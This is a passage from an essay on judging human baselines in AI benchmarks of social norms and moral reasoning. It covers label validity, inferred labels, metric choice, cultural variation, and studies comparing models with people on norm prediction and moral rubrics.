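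A late score of 95% also leaves little room for wrong labels, because a model that works out the science should miss a question with a wrong key unless its own error happens to match the key. According to labindex.pages.dev, Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the Diamond questions may be invalid. If the full set had the same share of invalid questions, they could account for at most 10 of the 35 points that experts lost in 2023, even if the experts missed every one of them.

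But the full set probably has a higher share of faulty questions. Diamond contains only the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts missed. Requiring both experts to be right removes many faulty questions, so high scores on Diamond are weaker evidence about the 250 questions left out. The questions have also been public since 2023. A model that saw the answer key in training could match even its wrong answers, so a high score would not show that the labels are right.

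A similar rise on SNIC would be harder to interpret. GPQA's labels rest on scientific facts, so a model that keeps agreeing with them has probably worked out the answers. SNIC's labels passed a popularity vote, so later success would show that models can predict the popular answer, but not that the people who chose another object were wrong. Experts provided evidence of such mistakes for GPQA, but SNIC has no comparable group.

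### An order of checks

An author with modest scores on both sides should begin with the checks that use existing answers, since a flaw in the answers or labels would spoil any later experiment. Testing experts should come last because they are expensive and scenes with missing facts would waste their time. The table applies this order to the mug items, using invented results.

| Check | Result | Wording that it justifies |
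|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention checks, response format | Many participants failed the checks | "We do not have a usable human baseline." |
| 2. Accuracy on each item | High on half the items, near chance on the rest | "People scored 90% on 50 scenes and divided evenly on the other 50." |
| 3. Agreement between people, compared with agreement with the label | People agree against 40 labels, and a second derivation supports them | "We corrected 40 labels. People then scored 98%." |
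| 4. Missing facts supplied to new participants | Accuracy jumps | "People scored 60% on the original scenes and 95% once we stated the speaker's purpose." |
| 5. Experts, more time or better pay | Accuracy rises | "The task is hard for untrained people with one minute per scene." |
| 5. Experts, more time or better pay | Accuracy stays the same and experts disagree | "Informed people disagree about these scenes. Accuracy measures agreement with the most common answer." |

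More than one check can come back positive, so the author should continue after the first that does. For example, correcting 10 labels may raise accuracy from 60% to 66% and leave most of the shortfall unexplained. In the third check, deriving the labels a second time works only if they follow from a rule. If they record opinion, the author should ask more people from the same community.

A claim about the model needs its own evidence. Once the author has confirmed the labels, and people who have the necessary facts agree on them, the author can fairly report as a weakness that the model gets scenes wrong on which informed people agree. The stronger claim that the model does not know the norm requires asking it about the norm directly.

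An author who has done none of these checks can still publish the scores and write, "People and the model both scored 60%, and we have not established why." The published SNIC results support a slightly stronger statement: "On 51 scenes chosen because the intended object won or tied the vote, half of people's responses named only that object, and another third named it along with others. Eleven mostly small models averaged 53%. On a larger set of generated scenes, GPT-4.1 applied the norms almost perfectly when the prompt listed them."

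## Interpreting models that match or outscore people

Suppose a newer model scores 80% on the hundred mug items, nine points above the average office worker. If the labels follow from the notice on the kitchen wall, the model applied the rule correctly more often than the average worker did. If they come from a vote, the model picked the popular answer more often, which it could do without having better judgment about mugs.

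### Estimating an average and giving an opinion

Five colleagues rate how appropriate it is to give a visitor a tea-stained mug, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They answer 2, 4, 5, 7 and 7. The average is 5, and their answers differ from it by 1.6 points on average. A model that answers 6 is 1 point away, closer than three of the five colleagues. The colleagues made no mistakes, since each gave an honest opinion, while the model was estimating the average of those opinions.

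*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, by Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, made this comparison using 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus, that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 to 9, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The models had to estimate each scenario's average rating to two decimal places, and the researchers averaged five estimates from each model.

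| Model | Average distance from people's average (points) | People it beat (%) | People it beat after rounding to whole numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0 | 96.0 |

The reported sampling error implies that individual ratings of a typical scenario have a standard deviation of about 2 points. A typical person's rating would then be about 1.6 points from the average, more than twice as far as GPT-4.5's.

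Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that people and models had different tasks, but they defend the comparison. They argue that someone who rates crying on a bus is mostly reporting what she thinks the shared norm is, so her rating is also an estimate of that norm. This is plausible for belching at a family dinner, but less so for bringing a dog to a bar, where some people's ratings may just reflect whether they like dogs.

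The same team later ran a fairer test that gave people the same question as the models. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people estimated the average American rating of the scenarios. Six models still clearly beat the average person, so the difference in tasks cannot fully explain the models' advantage. Many people gave extreme answers even though they were supposed to estimate an average. However, people's errors differed, so averaging many of their estimates greatly improved accuracy. Averaging several models' estimates helped little, because the models tended to make the same errors. Combining people's and models' estimates worked best.

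*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* reports that some researchers explain why models match or outscore people by describing models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". Many people wrote the training text, so a model may learn how common a view is, while one person mainly knows the views of her own circle.

A low average error can hide very odd answers. People rated reading in class 7.89 on average, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated it about 2. People rated reading in church 6.43, but GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73. The researchers suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models interpreted the phrase as being absorbed in a private book. The scenario doesn't specify which, so the models may have misread an ambiguous phrase rather than misunderstood how to behave in church.

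*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that models can track which scenarios people find confusing, and that they match people's judgments better on clear scenarios. Models also predict fairly well how much people's answers vary, but they estimate their own error poorly. A benchmark author could therefore use a model to look for unclear items, but should not rely on it to flag the items it gets wrong.

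### Norms in other societies

The same kind of prediction is much less accurate when a model has to distinguish between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used ratings of 150 scenarios by 25,422 people in 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating for each scenario.

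The models made societies look too similar. On average, the spread of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. The correlation between estimated and measured averages across societies was 0.23 to 0.33 for a typical scenario. GPT-5's correlation was fairly high for kissing (0.62) but close to zero for talking in various situations (0.07).

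Within a single society, the models' estimates correlated with the survey results at 0.83 to 0.87. A model can score well within every society by reproducing judgments that people share almost everywhere, for instance that shouting in anger is usually worse than eating. A program that gave all 90 societies the same ratings might also score well on this measure.

Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents. GPT-5, which had beaten 99.1% of the Americans in the earlier study, beat 55% of a society's respondents on average, and only 5% in the society where it did worst. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 82% and a low of 17%. The two studies used different scenarios and scales, so culture alone does not explain the drop. The models also rated behaviour more harshly overall than people did, which increased their errors even where they ranked the scenarios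 correctly.

In a typical society, about 70% of respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. This probably doesn't explain the weak results, since students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely helped. Asking in the local language improved the results modestly.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their estimates for the United States. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of other countries. A benchmark author should therefore name the community in the prompt. If a model predicts American opinion better than Americans do, that is poor evidence of how it would compare with Algerians at predicting Algerian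 opinion.

### Labels that the model helped to set

*Beyond Human Judgment*, by Skorski and Landowska, reports that models usually did better than human annotators at recognising moral concerns in texts. The study covered more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people, on over 100,000 tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments. People and models judged whether each text expressed each of five concerns, such as care or fairness.

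There was no answer key. Skorski and Landowska inferred the true labels with a version of the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates the labels and the reliability of each annotator together. One way to picture it is as a cycle. Start with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and use it to estimate how often each annotator misses a concern and how often she sees one that isn't there. Then recalculate the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeat until the numbers settle. For each text, the probability of a label is proportional to

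(how common the label is) × (the chance that each annotator would give her answer if that label were true), multiplied over all annotators.

Suppose one text in ten expresses a concern about fairness. An annotator marks 50% of the texts that do and 10% of those that don't. She therefore marks 5% of all texts correctly (0.1 × 0.5) and 9% wrongly (0.9 × 0.1), so the probability that a text she marks expresses the concern is 0.05 / 0.14, or 36%.

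In the study, the language model served as one more annotator. Suppose it marks the concern as present in 80% of the texts that express it and 15% of those that don't. The table shows how the model's answer changes the probability that the concern is present.

| Annotator's answer | Without the model (%) | If the model also answers yes (%) | If the model answers no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 36 | 75 | 12 |
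| No | 6 | 25 | 1 |

When the annotator answers yes, the model's answer decides whether the inferred label is "present" or "absent". The researchers then score the model against labels it helped to decide. People also helped to decide the labels, so they have the same kind of advantage, but the model's influence can be much larger. In the news collection, at least two thirds of the texts had only one human annotator. The 654 people labelled an average of about 112 texts each, while the model labelled all 54,867.

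The next table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the five concerns.

| Answerer | Tweets (%) | News (%) | Reddit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 70 | 63 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82 | 79 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | 82 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 84 | 83 |

On single concerns, and on whether a text expressed any concern, people averaged between 62% and 76%. Most model scores were higher, though DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below people on fairness in the Reddit comments. The models' lead was largest on the news extracts, where their answers had the most influence on the labels. But the annotators for the news extracts were also crowdworkers rather than trained coders, which could explain the larger lead even if the labels were unbiased.

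A cleaner design would infer the labels without the model and score each person against labels inferred from the other annotators. Skorski and Landowska argue that an earlier study's rankings, made by leaving out one annotator at a time, are statistically unreliable. This is a problem when a text has only one or two annotators, but it is a reason to collect more annotations.

The inferred labels also differ a lot from majority votes. On average, annotators missed 52.7% of the concerns that the method counted as present. The method can count a concern as present even when most annotators missed it, because annotators seldom marked concerns that it counted as absent. A "yes" is therefore much stronger evidence than a "no", and at the study's average error rates it takes about three noes to cancel one yes.

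Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert check posts in which a model had marked many more moral concerns than people had, and the expert agreed with the model in most cases. In one, a commenter urges someone to report a stolen cat to the police. No annotator had marked any moral language, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. The check supports the claim that people overlook moral content, but it covered only cases where the model marked more, so it could not measure how often people correctly marked something the model missed.

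### How the metric can decide the winner

Even if the labels are right, whether people or models score higher can depend on the metric. The models in the study missed 19.4% of the concerns on average, while people missed 52.7%. But the models marked a concern in 16.1% of the texts without one, compared with 10.1% for people. Balanced accuracy is then (47.3 + 89.9) / 2 = 68.6% for people and (80.6 + 83.9) / 2 = 82.3% for models.

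Plain accuracy depends on how many texts express the concern.

| Texts that express the concern (%) | People's accuracy (%) | Models' accuracy (%) | Accuracy of marking nothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| 30 | 77.1 | 82.9 | 70.0 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

People have higher plain accuracy than models if fewer than about 15% of the texts express the concern, and models do otherwise. At 10%, a program that never marks the concern is more accurate than both, which is a good reason not to rely on plain accuracy here. Balanced accuracy isn't neutral either, because if 100 texts express the concern and 900 don't, it counts one miss as much as nine false alarms.

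The author can instead count the errors and decide how bad each kind is. Among 1,000 texts of which 100 express a concern, people would find 47 of the concerns and wrongly mark 91 other texts. Models would find 81 and wrongly mark 145. The models would therefore find about 34 more concerns but raise 54 more false alarms, which makes them the better choice if a miss is at least 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A researcher searching for rare examples to read herself would probably accept the extra false alarms, but a forum that automatically warns users for moralising might not.

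If the inferred labels are right, the models are better than people at telling the two kinds of case apart, not just readier to answer yes. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this ability from readiness to answer yes, and at these average rates it gives an ability score of about 1.2 for people and 1.9 for models.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can match people's labels without matching their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, by Machidon and colleagues, tested this on 500 items from ETHICS, an older benchmark of moral questions. Three annotators judged each item, and for many items they also chose a reason from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the items, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

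In one item, someone asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver replies that he doesn't have to because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all items of this type, people's most common reason was "irrelevant" (38%), and the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

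The difference could matter when an excuse is irrelevant but harmless. In one example, someone who is asked whether he is supposed to walk the dog soon says he doesn't have to because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators rejected this as irrelevant. Several models rejected it as morally wrong, which is an odd objection, and one smaller model accepted it.

However, people often disagreed about reasons too. Two annotators chose the same reason (for example, that an excuse was irrelevant or morally wrong) 63% of the time, while a person and a model did so 54% of the time. The 54% includes weaker open models, so it may understate how often the leading models agree with people. The annotators came from a group of only five people with similar Central European backgrounds, and a more varied group might have disagreed more. The study therefore shows a consistent difference in emphasis, but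 it doesn't show that models' reasons are outside the normal human range. Also, the reason a person or model states may not be what produced the verdict.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a larger difference. People and five models read about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They then rated the physician's character and possible motives from 1 to 6. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human ratings come from the smaller of two samples, which had 125 people.

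| Answerer | Good character | Wish to help others | Wish to harm a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |

People and models all thought better of a physician who reported fraud. But people suspected the physician of more hostility and did not see them as more eager to help others, while every model inferred a stronger wish to help. In four of the five models, ratings of hostility were also less closely related to ratings of character than in people.

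For this sample, people's and models' character ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95, but each correlation compares only four averages, one for each action the physician might take. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated staying silent and going to the newspaper almost identically. A model's ratings can therefore correlate highly with people's even when the model misses a distinction that people make.

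The models' ratings of the physician may still be right, since they concern motives that readers have to guess, and people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. The optimistic ratings are errors if the benchmark is meant to predict how colleagues will react, but if it is meant to test fair judgment, the author needs some reason other than popularity to prefer the human answer.

### When the human standard is incomplete

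A model can also lose marks because the human standard leaves out good answers. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this happened on MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for analysing each case, and an automated judge checks whether a model's analysis meets them. When Zhu and Lazar rescored 13 models, the average was 70.9%.

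The models first did the philosophers' own task, writing criteria for 100 cases. The lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, although the same models' ordinary analyses covered only 68% to 72%. So when an analysis omits a consideration, that is weak evidence that the model could not have thought of it. But Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, covered 86%. Small models may know most of the relevant considerations, or any long list of general points may cover most of a philosopher's list.

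In comparisons with 11 models on another 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points found only in a model's list and 2,542 found only in the philosophers'. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma fairly or suggesting concrete steps. The philosophers had slightly more points of their own on consequences, harm and benefit, 917 against 878. These counts are good evidence that the philosophers' criteria are incomplete, but weaker evidence that models identify more of what is morally at stake.

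Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria against MoReBench's requirement that each criterion reflect what most good answers would include. They rewrote 44% of the criteria, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes, and the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original criteria combined several demands, so an answer could make the main point and still fail. But general criteria are easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% on the revised criteria, barely below Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2%. The rewriting may have removed unfair demands, legitimate ones or both.

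As Zhu and Lazar point out, no human-written analyses were scored against the criteria, so nobody can tell whether a score of 60% would be above or below human level. An author could find out by giving other philosophers the same instructions as the models and scoring their analyses. If the philosophers also scored about 70%, the criteria would be a poor basis for saying that models reason badly.

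### Whether to take a higher score at face value

An author who treats a model's score of 60%, against 71% for people, as evidence of a weakness should be willing to treat a score of 80% as evidence of a strength. It would be unfair to ask about the model's reasons and hidden shortcuts only when it outscores people. People also use shortcuts, give different reasons for the same verdict and overlook things when they are tired. If a forum owner wants to know what most users would think of a post, a model that predicts this better than a volunteer moderator is more useful to her, however it does so.

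This argument is convincing for the skill the labels measure, but it fails when the author applies it to a different skill. For example, a model that perfectly predicted opinion in the town that approves of landlords turning away foreigners would still be a poor source of moral advice.

There is also a practical objection that applies even if the model is more accurate than the average person. A thousand moderators make different mistakes, so a user who gets an unfair ruling from one may get a fair one from the next. A model that misjudges how appropriate it is to read in church will repeat that mistake on every forum that uses it, and asking a second model may not help.

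Before claiming that a model does more than predict verdicts well, the author should give people the same prediction task, keep the model's answers out of the labels, and add cases in which a good reason and a bad one lead to different verdicts. If the 80% on the mug items comes from voted labels and the author has done none of this, the author could fairly write, "The model chose the office's most popular answer more often than the average worker did." If the labels follow from the notice and the model and workers were tested under the same conditions, the author can write, "The model applied the rule more accurately than the average worker."
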